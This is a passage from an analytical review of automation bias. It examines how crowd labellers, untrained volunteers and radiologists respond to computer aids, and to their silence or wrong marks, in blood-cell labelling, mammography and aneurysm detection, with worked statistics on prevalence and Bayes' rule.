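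But an accurate correction would also tend to raise misses here. Suppose a player catches 62% of blasts and gives false alarms on 12% of normal cells. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, she answers "blast" for 124 blasts and 96 normal cells, so only 56% of her "blast" answers are right. When she is more doubtful, the true probability of a blast is surely below 50%, so the correction changes those answers to "normal". At the rates that Epping and colleagues report after correction, she would miss 116 blasts instead of 76, but her total errors would fall from 172 to 140. The correction makes her probabilities more accurate, but using a 50% cut-off to turn them into answers treats a missed blast as no worse than a false alarm.

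Averaging nine of these corrected probabilities didn't help much. The crowd still missed about 55% of the blasts, because averaging doesn't combine the evidence that different people have. Suppose nine people each put the chance of a blast at 40%, when 20% of all cells are blasts. Each has seen something that raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3. If just two of them noticed independent signs, the combined odds would be 16:9, a probability of 64%. The average is still 40%, so the cell gets the label "normal".

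The data show the same underestimate. In one set of crowd labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were in fact blasts. Epping and colleagues therefore also applied the correction to the crowd's averages, using the averages on the test images to find α and β. The crowd's miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

This step raises many of the averages above 50% but does not change their order, so it has the same effect on the labels as lowering the cut-off. A company that only needs labels could instead choose a lower cut-off by checking which one works best on the test images. The correction is more useful if the company also needs reliable probabilities. Of the methods Epping and colleagues tried, correcting both the individuals and the crowd gave the probabilities closest to the true share of blasts.

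They did not try correcting the crowd alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on correcting individuals first. The contests with equal numbers of blasts and normal cells suggest that individual correction matters. In those contests, Epping and colleagues found that it raised the crowd's accuracy from 88.3% to 96.7% when they used all the available answers, although it didn't make individual players more accurate. It moved unreliable players' answers towards 50%, which gave them less influence on the average. Prevalence was also not low enough to pull the corrected answers below the cut-off.

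### Models trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues used each set of labels to train image-recognition models, then tested them on cells outside the training set. The models' errors followed the same pattern as the errors in the labels. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, models trained on majority votes missed 24% of blasts, and those trained on average probabilities missed fewer. Models trained on labels with both corrections missed the fewest. Balanced feedback also brought the models' misses and false alarms closer together.

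The 24% is slightly better than the 28% of blasts that the majority-vote labels missed. A model can outperform its labels if the mistakes are scattered, because it learns from many similar cells, most of which may have the right label. In Epping and colleagues' experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, labels that were 73.5% accurate produced models that were 81% accurate on new images. But when labels are wrong about most cells of some kind, a model has no majority of correct examples to learn from. The labels with only individual correction missed more than half the blasts, and models trained on them did no better.

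The models' probabilities were less accurate than the crowd probabilities they were trained on, even with both corrections. Anyone who plans to act on a model's probability that a cell is a blast would need to check and correct it again.

### How far the results extend

A prevalence of 20% is not very low. In the American hospital where Evans and colleagues tested radiologists, only about 0.3% of routine mammograms showed cancer. If 1% of cells in the real work were blasts, a set of 200 test images with the same prevalence would contain two blasts, far too few for a reliable correction. A test set that is half blasts would contain enough, but a correction fitted to it will overestimate the chance of a blast when blasts are rare, unless someone adjusts it for the difference in prevalence.

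The feedback and the corrections also depend on known answers. Three specialists had judged the blood cells beforehand, and players used a third of their effort on images that needed no label. This approach may be practical for blood cells, but it is much harder where nobody has a set of confirmed examples or where experts disagree about them.

Balanced feedback also increased false alarms. As in baggage screening, each extra find comes with more false alarms when positives are rarer. If the miss rate falls and the false alarm rate rises by the same number of percentage points, each extra blast found comes with four extra false alarms at a prevalence of 20%, but 99 at 1%.

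Two of the six authors, Gunnar Epping and Erik Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, which created DiagnosUs and has a commercial interest in evidence that crowds can label rare abnormalities well. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two kinds of feedback fairly trustworthy, and Lyu and Wolfe found similar effects of feedback. The drop in misses to 9% has less independent support. It comes from one task on one platform, and crowds simulated in the same way would need to do as well on other rare events before a company could expect similar results.

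## Laboratory mammogram search: what readers miss when the aid is silent

The people who labelled blood cells worked without an aid. To measure what the absence of an alert adds to the effect of rarity, an experimenter must have some people search with an aid and others without it, on thousands of images in which the position of every cancer is known. Radiologists seldom have time for such experiments, so Melina Kunar and her colleagues at the University of Warwick run them with volunteers who have no medical training.

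The volunteers search real mammograms from a public database. The original images show no cancer, but the researchers paste a cancer from another woman's mammogram into some of them. After practising until they can recognise the cancers, volunteers see one image at a time and press a key to report whether it contains a cancer. They get no feedback, though they can correct a mistaken keypress. In most of the experiments, a red box stands in for computer-aided detection (CAD). The researchers, rather than software, decide which images get a box and where it goes, so they know exactly how informative a box or its absence is.

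Researchers who want cancers to be rare usually put them in 10% of the images, but in a screening clinic fewer than 1% of cases have one. The pasted cancers are also easier to see than many real ones, because the researchers place them where they are clear to anyone who looks straight at them. The advantage is that searchers could have found every cancer, unlike some of the bombs hidden in laptops, so a miss by someone using the aid can count as automation bias.

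### Searching with and without the aid

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) made cancers even rarer, at 2% of images. Without an aid, 24 volunteers searched 1,000 images for one particular cancer they had learned to recognise. They missed it 10.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% when half the images contained it. Another 24 people searched 5,000 images over five sessions with an aid that drew a red box on some images. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were outside the box on an image that had one, and 20 were on images with no box. The aid also drew boxes on 1,170 of the 4,900 images without cancer.

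Radiologists look for many kinds of abnormality, so the researchers repeated the comparison with four cancers and four benign masses as targets, again with 24 people in each group. Cancers appeared on 2% of these images and benign masses on another 2%.

| Target | Cancers missed with no aid | Missed inside a box | Missed outside the box | Missed on images with no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
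| Several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

When there was one known cancer, people with the aid missed unmarked cancers at two and a half times the overall miss rate of people without it. The help they got with marked cancers did not make up for this. Weighting the three kinds of cancer by how often they occurred gives an overall miss rate of 0.60 × 5.6% + 0.20 × 14.8% + 0.20 × 25.8% = 11.5%. This is slightly higher than the rate without the aid, but the difference is too small to mean much.

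Readers missed this many unmarked cancers only when cancers were rare. When half the images contained a cancer, the aided group missed 1.7% of the unmarked cancers, and an unmarked image had a 21% chance of containing one (20 of 96 images). When 2% of images contained a cancer, that chance was 0.5% (20 of 3,750), about a quarter of the overall prevalence. Some of the rise from 10.2% to 25.8% is therefore probably the ordinary low-prevalence effect, which would also have appeared in an unaided search at a prevalence of 0.5%. Nobody in the experiment searched unaided at that prevalence, so the data can't separate the effect of rarity among the unmarked images from the effect of believing that the aid would catch everything.

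These volunteers seem mainly to have become worse at telling the images apart, whereas the low-prevalence effect usually makes people stricter. They gave false alarms on 2.0% of the unmarked harmless images, compared with 0.2% in the unaided group. Based on these averages, d′ was about 2.7 on unmarked images and 4.1 with no aid, while the criterion was nearly the same (0.7 and 0.8). The figures are rough, and a few careless volunteers could account for much of the rise in false alarms. Still, shorter looks should lower d′, and people with the aid took an average of 0.67 seconds to dismiss an unmarked harmless image, compared with 0.93 seconds for people without it.

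At those speeds, each aided volunteer saved about 16 minutes over the 3,750 unmarked images and missed about three more cancers. In a clinic, that would be far too many missed cancers for the time saved, but the volunteers faced no consequences for a miss. The aided group also searched five times as many images, so boredom may partly explain why they searched faster.

The results with several kinds of mass are harder to interpret. People with the aid missed a slightly smaller share of the unmarked cancers than people without it, and by the same weighting their overall miss rate was about 10%, half the unaided rate. Kunar and colleagues conclude that people miss more when a box is missing or misplaced than when they have no aid, and later papers from Warwick repeat this. The claim about missing boxes rests on the experiment with one known cancer.

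However, the aided group gave false alarms on 32% of unmarked harmless images, compared with 13% of harmless images for the unaided group. People who answer "present" that often will catch more cancers regardless of how well they search. The aid probably didn't cause all of these false alarms. In a block where half the images contained a mass, the same people had a false alarm rate of 27% on unmarked images. When 24 new people did only that block with the same aid, their rate was 7%. Something about the earlier volunteers or their long sessions had made them unusually ready to report a mass.

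The new group therefore gives a cleaner comparison, and it again shows harm when the aid is silent. People in this group missed 14.6% of the cancers the aid left unmarked, while unaided people at the same prevalence missed 8.5%. By a rough calculation, the difference barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Misplaced boxes affected how volunteers classified masses as well as whether they found them. Volunteers in the long-session group correctly classified 74% of the cancers they found on images with no box, but only 60% of those they found outside a box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have come to believe that the aid could distinguish cancers from benign masses, so any mass it had not marked was probably harmless. The Warwick group has found this effect in some experiments but not others.

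### What people leave unsearched

Response times show that people hurried, but eye tracking can show where they didn't look. In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues reported that people with an aid looked at a smaller part of the display than people without one. The volunteers were untrained and searched artificial displays for a letter, a task that required no medical knowledge. Searchers will miss a target in the part they don't search if the aid hasn't marked it, however lenient their criterion is.

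Drew and other colleagues studied the question again in 2020, this time with rare targets. According to Kunar, wrong marks did more harm when targets appeared in 10% of displays than when they were common. The harm was smaller when people had to click on an area to see the aid's result for it than when marks appeared automatically. Drew and colleagues compared each arrangement with a search that had no aid, which allows a direct estimate of harm, but they did not compare the two arrangements with each other.

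### When the marks appear

Kunar made that comparison in two experiments with 20 volunteers each, using mammograms. In each condition, a volunteer searched 1,000 images:

| | Images with a cancer | Harmless images | Share with a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 80 (60 of them with the cancer inside it) | 225 | 26% |
| No box | 20 | 675 | 2.9% |

An image with no box was less than a third as likely as the average image to contain a cancer, so a careful reader could reasonably give it somewhat less attention, but not skip it. If looking finds 90% of such cancers, the formula from the first section makes it worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as the effort of looking. Missing a cancer is surely that much worse than spending a second or two on an image.

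In one session of the first experiment, the aid's boxes appeared with the mammogram. In the other, volunteers answered without any boxes and could then ask to see the image again with them. Volunteers missed 26% of cancers when the boxes appeared at once and 32% when they had to ask, with false-alarm rates of 30% and 17%. Taken at face value, these averages mean that showing the boxes at once produced about 20 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If only 1% of images contained a cancer, the same rates would produce about 215 for each.

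Volunteers asked for the aid on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer. A basic weakness of help on request is that a reader who has overlooked a cancer may feel no doubt about the image, and so have no reason to ask. The volunteers asked for the aid on roughly 40% of the images with a cancer, and the aid put a box around 60% of cancers. If their requests were unrelated to which cancers the aid marked, they saw a correct box for only about a quarter of the cancers.

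The volunteers in this experiment also gave many of their answers within a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search. Kunar discarded 14% of the data as outliers and encouraged the volunteers in the next experiment to take their time.

In that experiment, volunteers answered without boxes, then had to look at the image again with the aid's output and answer a second time. American regulators require radiologists to use CAD in this order. The volunteers missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Kunar recommends that clinics delay the boxes by default.

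The benefit was uneven, though. Delaying the boxes reduced misses on cancers that lay outside a box. On cancers inside a box, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people who had already answered "absent" were reluctant to change their minds. When the aid was silent and showed no box, the delay made no significant difference.

The fall from 29% to 21% may also overstate the benefit of delaying the boxes. The paper's main statistical test gives equal weight to cancers inside a box, outside a box and on images with no box, although the first kind was three times as common as either of the others. If the 29% and 21% averages are weighted the same way, then out of 100 cancers, volunteers with delayed boxes found about six more of the 40 that the aid failed to mark correctly but missed three more of the 60 that it marked. The net gain would be about three cancers per 100 rather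 than eight.

Kunar attributes the gain to volunteers who had seen nothing, assumed when a box appeared that the aid had caught something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present". Volunteers did not have to point to the cancer, so this answer would have counted as a find even if the box was in the wrong place. But the same assumption should have led to more false alarms on harmless images with a box, and false alarms did not increase. It seems more likely that volunteers had already found some of these cancers on their first look, before a misplaced box could draw their eyes away. They spent about 1.25 seconds on the first look and only half a second on the second, so they can't have searched much more once the boxes appeared.

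One drawback of looking first is that readers may search less carefully if they expect the aid to catch what they miss. Du-Crow and colleagues tested this by tracking the eyes of non-experts who searched synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. On their first look, people covered less of the image when the aid was due to follow than when there was no aid.

The lower miss rate with delayed boxes is compatible with this concern, although Kunar takes it as evidence against it. Suppose people would find 80% of the unmarked cancers with no aid, 70% if they looked before the aid appeared, and 60% if the boxes appeared at once. Delaying the boxes would then be an improvement, but the safety-net effect would still make people miss ten more of every hundred unmarked cancers than they would with no aid. Kunar's volunteers always had an aid, so her experiments compare only the 70% with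 the 60%. Detecting the drop from 80% requires an unaided condition, like the one Du-Crow and colleagues included. However, they measured how much of the image people covered, and a smaller area does not always mean more misses.

### What the message says

A red box on a mammogram attracts the eye and can hide some of the tissue. Some newer screening systems instead give a verdict on the whole case, to recall the woman for more tests or not. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested verdicts of this kind, printed beside the image, in four experiments with 152 volunteers in all:

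| Volunteers | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Each volunteer saw 300 images, of which 30 contained a cancer. The aid marked 20 of those 30 "Cancer Present", along with 90 of the 270 cancer-free images, and marked the rest "Cancer Absent". "Cancer Present" was therefore correct for 20 of 110 images (18%) and "Cancer Absent" for 180 of 190 (95%). The researchers told volunteers that the aid would sometimes be wrong but not how often, and without feedback the volunteers had little chance of working it out.

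The aid was only twice as likely to flag an image with a cancer as one without, so a flag doubled the odds of a cancer and the lack of a flag halved them. A well-informed reader would have let the aid change her judgement only a little.

On average, volunteers missed more cancers on unflagged images than on flagged ones. When every image carried a message, rather than only the flagged ones, this gap was wider and volunteers missed more cancers overall.

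An explicit "Cancer Absent" message and a missing message give a reader the same information. Both were used for the same 190 images, and both left a 5% chance of cancer, so someone who reasoned by Bayes' rule would treat them alike. People did not, most likely because a missing message leaves the reader to decide from the image, whereas "Cancer Absent" supplies an answer that she only has to accept. Patterson and Kunar had predicted that people would search more exhaustively when the aid made no explicit recommendation.

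The results don't establish that people searched less, though. Volunteers demanded more evidence before reporting a cancer on unflagged images than on flagged ones, and this difference was larger when every image carried a message. A person who has read "Cancer Absent" may search just as thoroughly but look at a doubtful shape and dismiss it. An eye tracker could show whether people never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. If they look at it and still answer "absent", requiring them to search longer will not help much.

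The wording also changes how a missed cancer is classified. It is an omission error if the aid showed no message, but a commission error if the reader agreed with a wrong "Cancer Absent" message. A hospital that counted the two separately could print a message on every case and record fewer omission errors while missing more cancers.

In one of the four groups, volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, the reverse of an over-reliance effect. The word "likely" may have led them to second-guess the aid, although the other group that saw "Cancer Likely" did not show this reversal, and the mammograms were the same in all four experiments. Patterson and Kunar do not explain the result.

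It also weakens their main comparison. To test the effect of explicit negative messages, they compared the two groups that had them with the two that did not, and the odd group is one of the two without them. Its reversed gap lowers the average gap for images with no message, which makes the gap with explicit messages look wider by comparison. The same group also affects the finding that the gap was wider with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". Until someone repeats that experiment, the size of both effects is uncertain.

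A larger problem is that nobody searched without an aid. Patterson and Kunar measure over-reliance as the difference between misses on unflagged and flagged images, but the same difference can arise in opposite ways. Suppose that people miss 30% of cancers when they have no aid:

| Case | Missed when flagged | Missed when unflagged | Gap | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points | Flags help and silence does no harm |
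| B | 30% | 50% | 20 points | Flags do nothing and silence does harm |

The study therefore can't show that a missing message, or even a "Cancer Absent" message, made anyone perform worse than they would have without the aid. A wider gap could simply mean that people made better use of the flags. Patterson and Kunar acknowledge that a comparison with unaided search is still needed.

The experiments support a ranking of the four wordings. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared on flagged images and the others had no message, and the groups did not differ significantly in false alarms. Patterson and Kunar recommend trying that design in clinics. A trial is reasonable, but radiologists may soon lose confidence in a system that prints "Cancer Present" on images that are mostly harmless. The volunteers worked for only about half an hour, without feedback, so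 the cry-wolf effect had little chance to develop.

### Warning people about the aid

A simpler remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson tried this in three experiments with 40 volunteers each (*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, 2023). In each experiment, half read a statement in favour of the red boxes and half read a warning.

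One group of volunteers read a mild warning, a single sentence in bold red type, that the boxes were likely to cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The other group read that the boxes had greatly helped people find cancers. Half the images contained a mass, and the two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

The strong warning told volunteers that people can rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes were often incorrect, and that they should ignore them. The other group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and that they should use them. The researchers tested these instructions with cancers in half the images, and then with cancers in 10%:

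| Compared with people told to use the boxes, those told to ignore them... | Cancers in 50% of images | Cancers in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers inside a box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Missed cancers outside the box | Less often | No significant difference |
| Missed cancers on images with no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
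| Gave false alarms on harmless images with a box | Less often | Less often |

The strong warning thus reduced one kind of error at both prevalences and another only when cancers were common. The evidence for the drop in misses is weak: it ranks as "anecdotal", the lowest grade on the scale Kunar and Watson use. The evidence for fewer false alarms at 10% prevalence is stronger.

No warning in any of the experiments reduced misses on images with no box, since there was no box to remind readers of the warning. The training in Skitka's flight simulator had the same limitation, probably for the same reason.

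Even people who had read the strong warning still missed fewer cancers inside a box than elsewhere, so they had not fully ignored the boxes. Kunar and Watson think that bright marks attract attention whether or not people want them to, which would explain why people who read the warning kept most of the aid's benefit. It may also mean that instructions alone can never get readers to search exactly as they would without an aid.

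None of the three experiments included a group that read neither praise nor a warning, so when the groups differed, praise may have made one group worse without the warning making the other better. A hospital would need to know whether this happened, because if it did, the hospital could simply stop overselling the aid to its staff. Kunar and Watson expect companies to advertise the benefits of CAD and leave out its errors, and they recommend that clinics train readers to recognise when it can be wrong.

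A real clinic is also unlikely to adopt the strong warning, since a hospital that tells its readers to ignore an aid has little reason to buy one. It would be more practical to give readers an instruction about the images with no box, such as a minimum time to search each one, but Kunar and Watson did not test this. Forced delays did not help Wolfe's baggage searchers, so longer searches may not be enough unless readers also expect to find something.

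## Trained clinicians: responses to wrong machine findings

Film readers are the radiologists and other specialists who examine mammograms. They know much better what a cancer looks like than the volunteers in Kunar's experiments, who had no medical training, but in experiments they too recalled fewer cancers when software left the cancers unmarked. Radiologists also often gave wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion. It is harder to say how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers filled their test sets with machine errors.

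### Cancers that the software did not mark

In a British trial, Paul Taylor and colleagues tested a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker with 50 film readers. Each reader judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with the program's marks and once without, deciding each time whether to recall the woman for more tests. On average, the marks made no significant difference to the share of women with cancer or of healthy women that readers recalled. But the program missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its failures.

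In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a new set of 60 cases with many more CAD failures. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the program's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The program might have misled them, or the cancers might have been hard to see, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. Those readers recalled 68%.

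| Type of case | Number of cases | Recalled by readers with the marks | Recalled by readers without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The difference was largest for cancers with no marks, where readers with the aid recalled fewer than half as many as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers later reviewed all the cancers, knowing where they were, and based on their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, including four with no marks. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, missing an invisible cancer can't be automation bias, because the reader had no evidence to check.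 Without these cases, only five unmarked cancers were left, of which readers with the aid recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%.

The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with the aid recalled fewer cases of every kind, including healthy women and cancers marked in the right place, so they may simply have been stricter. A rough signal detection calculation suggests that, with the same added strictness on unmarked cancers, they would have recalled about 33% of them. They recalled 21%, so about half of the 25-point gap between the groups is specific to unmarked cancers.

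The original trial is another reason to think the two groups differed. Its program correctly marked about three quarters of the cancers. At the rates in the table, readers with the aid would recall about 70% of the cancers in such a set, and readers without it about 82%. But the trial found no such gap when the same people read every case with and without the aid.

An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same ten British breast-screening readers judge 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their gaze pattern changed only when the prompts were wrong. The sample was small, and the test set again contained an unusual number of AI errors. But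 a 32-point drop among the same readers is good evidence that the difference in Alberdi's study did not come only from who was in each group.

### How no mark comes to mean no cancer

The makers of CAD programs intended readers to examine the films first, then use the marks only to check for places they had overlooked. If a reader had already decided to recall a woman, the absence of a mark was not supposed to change that decision, so a program used as intended could add detections but never remove any.

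Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe three ways the aid can still lead a reader to miss a cancer. She may stop searching early because she has learned that images without marks rarely contain cancer. She may dismiss something suspicious because the program did not mark it. Or she may gradually demand stronger evidence for any recall the program doesn't support. In this last case, she may never knowingly break the rule. She looks at a doubtful shadow, provisionally decides against a recall, and waits to see whether a mark appears.

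The trial data suggest that readers used the lack of marks as reassurance. Readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between the two readings. When they had been unsure about a healthy woman without the aid, they tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. This helped healthy women, but a lack of marks would also reassure a reader who was unsure about a cancer.

Readers may also adopt a stricter threshold because the screening service has limited capacity. If an aid leads them to recall more women, the clinic may not be able to examine them all, so readers have to become stricter about other cases. They may then find more cancers in total but miss some they would have found without the aid. Alberdi and colleagues also argue that readers can depend on a program they don't trust. When a case is very uncertain and readers have no better information, they may still base their decision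 on the program's output.

These explanations imply different remedies. A clinic could make readers record a decision before they see the marks, much as Kunar recommends. That might stop them from ending the search early, but it wouldn't help a reader whose threshold had risen. The extra step would also take time, and a reader under more time pressure may search less.

Part of the readers' response to unmarked cases was reasonable. In Alberdi's test set, the program left 9 of the 30 cancers and 18 of the 30 healthy cases without marks, so a lack of marks halved the odds of cancer. A reader who knew this should have demanded twice as much evidence before recalling an unmarked case. By the signal detection formulas, that alone would cut her recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 23%, close to the 21% that the readers with the aid achieved. (The calculation assumes that the reader's evidence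 and the program's are independent, although both found many of the same cancers hard.)

But the same reader should also have been more willing to recall marked cases, because a mark raised the odds of cancer from 1:1 to 1.75:1. Readers with the aid instead recalled fewer of the marked cancers than readers without it, so they lost detections on unmarked cases without gaining any on marked ones. This is stronger evidence of a harmful response than the misses on unmarked cases alone.

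The readers had also learned to trust the lack of marks during the trial, when it was a more reliable sign that a case was healthy. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases had no marks, so cancer was present in between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases, depending on the set. In the new set, it was present in 33%. The researchers deliberately hid this change, and only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire that asked about it. Four of the ten thought that the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

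### Judging a negative result

A reader needs to know how often the program marks healthy images to judge how much a lack of marks means. The radiologists tested by Branch and colleagues seemed not to realise this. Their estimates of the chance of cancer varied with the imaginary program's stated false-alarm rate when its result was positive, but they ignored that rate when the result was negative.

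The following figures come from Bayes' rule, for a program with a 95% hit rate and a group of women in which 5% have cancer:

| False-alarm rate | Chance of cancer after a positive result | Chance of cancer after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the program flags 95% of images whether or not they show cancer, so its result doesn't change the 5% chance of cancer. A radiologist who ignores the false-alarm rate will treat a negative result from this program like one from the program in the first row.

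A program's false-positive rate matters even when its result is negative, though Branch and colleagues suggest that the rate seems irrelevant to someone looking at such a result. A program that flags nearly everything leaves few healthy images unflagged, so the cancers it misses make up a larger share of the unflagged images. In the example of 10,000 cases from the first section, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 75% would cut the number of unflagged cases from 9,415 to 2,485. Ten of them would still contain an event, so the false omission rate would rise from 0.11% to 0.40%.

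This matters for older mammography software, which placed about two marks per case on average. Alberdi and colleagues point out that when most marks are false, the lack of a mark may be more informative than a mark. If a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 75%, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.2, while a lack of marks divides them by 2.5, rather than by 9.5 as with the machine in the first section. Readers who ignore the false-alarm rate will give an older program's lack of marks too much weight.

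These radiologists also overestimated the chance of cancer after negative results (see the first section), but they made no recall decisions. When 25 non-professionals did the same task and also made recall decisions, those decisions closely followed their estimates. They sometimes recalled women whose chance of cancer was zero. Nobody has tested whether radiologists' decisions follow their estimates in the same way. Branch and colleagues recommend that CAD programs show the probability of cancer for each mammogram so readers don't have to work it out.

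### Which readers the aid helped

The British trial found no average effect, but the aid could still have helped some readers and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such differences in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They scored each reader's unaided performance as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without the aid.

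With the aid, the 44 readers with lower scores recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct recalls in total. The six readers with the highest scores recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with the aid, a loss of about 13 correct recalls. The program correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it was more likely to miss the cancers that readers also had trouble finding without help.

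This would explain why skilled readers could lose more. The program's failure to mark a cancer can only cause a miss if the reader might have recognised the cancer unaided. Without the aid, the six best readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%.

The result is tentative because the researchers chose the cutoffs for grouping readers after seeing where the aid appeared to help and to harm, which tends to exaggerate differences. People who did best on one reading are also likely to do somewhat worse on another, even if the aid has no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss, since a reader's overall score was only weakly related to the share of all cancers she recalled. But the six best readers did better than the others on the difficult cancers without the aid, so part of their drop could still be chance.

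### Following a wrong suggestion

When a program wrongly calls an image suspicious, a trained reader at least has something specific to check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well this check works. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

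RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group:

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were less easily misled than the others, but they still gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than either other group did.

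As in Patterson and Kunar's experiments, nobody worked without the aid, so these drops combine the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly, the 60-point drop would reflect a gain of about 20 points from right suggestions and a loss of about 40 from wrong ones. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the others, some of the drop would have occurred without any suggestions.

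The suggestions also came from the researchers rather than a working AI system, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. A BI-RADS error may not matter much, because a radiologist who confuses categories 1 and 2 hasn't missed a cancer. Both categories mean that the image shows nothing suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists accept wrong advice that looks credible, but it can't show how many patients such advice would harm.

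Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Doctors may therefore follow advice in general when they are unsure, without any special trust in machines. If so, hiding that a suggestion came from an AI would do little to protect them.

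RSNA's account of Dratsch's study proposes showing the system's confidence in each rating, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Dratsch and colleagues tested none of these. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, suggests that teaching may not be enough. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received wrong advice from a language model on three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm.

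### False aneurysm marks

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without it. The software put at least one false mark on ten of the scans and only correct marks on the other ten.

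The radiologists rated their suspicion for each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). False marks raised their suspicion on average, but this came mainly from the least experienced:

| Radiologists (three in each group) | Falsely marked places rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | The same places with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
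| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places when they used the AI, compared with 9 when they didn't. Believing a false mark could lead to another scan and some worry for the patient. The other two groups' recommendations hardly changed.

The same inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. With the AI, they correctly cleared 66% of the patients who had no aneurysm, down from 81%, though with so few cases that drop could be chance. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, the share correctly cleared stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from about 179 to 136 seconds. Judging the software's usefulness by its false marks alone would therefore be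 misleading.

Kim's results seem to conflict with Povyakalo's finding that the best readers lost the most, but Kim tested false marks, while most of Povyakalo's difficult cancers had no correct mark. An experienced radiologist can recognise that a false mark is on a normal loop in the artery and dismiss it. When the program marks nothing, her knowledge helps only if she keeps searching. The studies also measured expertise differently, Kim by years of experience and Povyakalo by skill at finding cancers, and both had very few people in their top group. Experience can reasonably be expected to protect radiologists from false marks, but there is little evidence that it protects them when a correct mark is missing.

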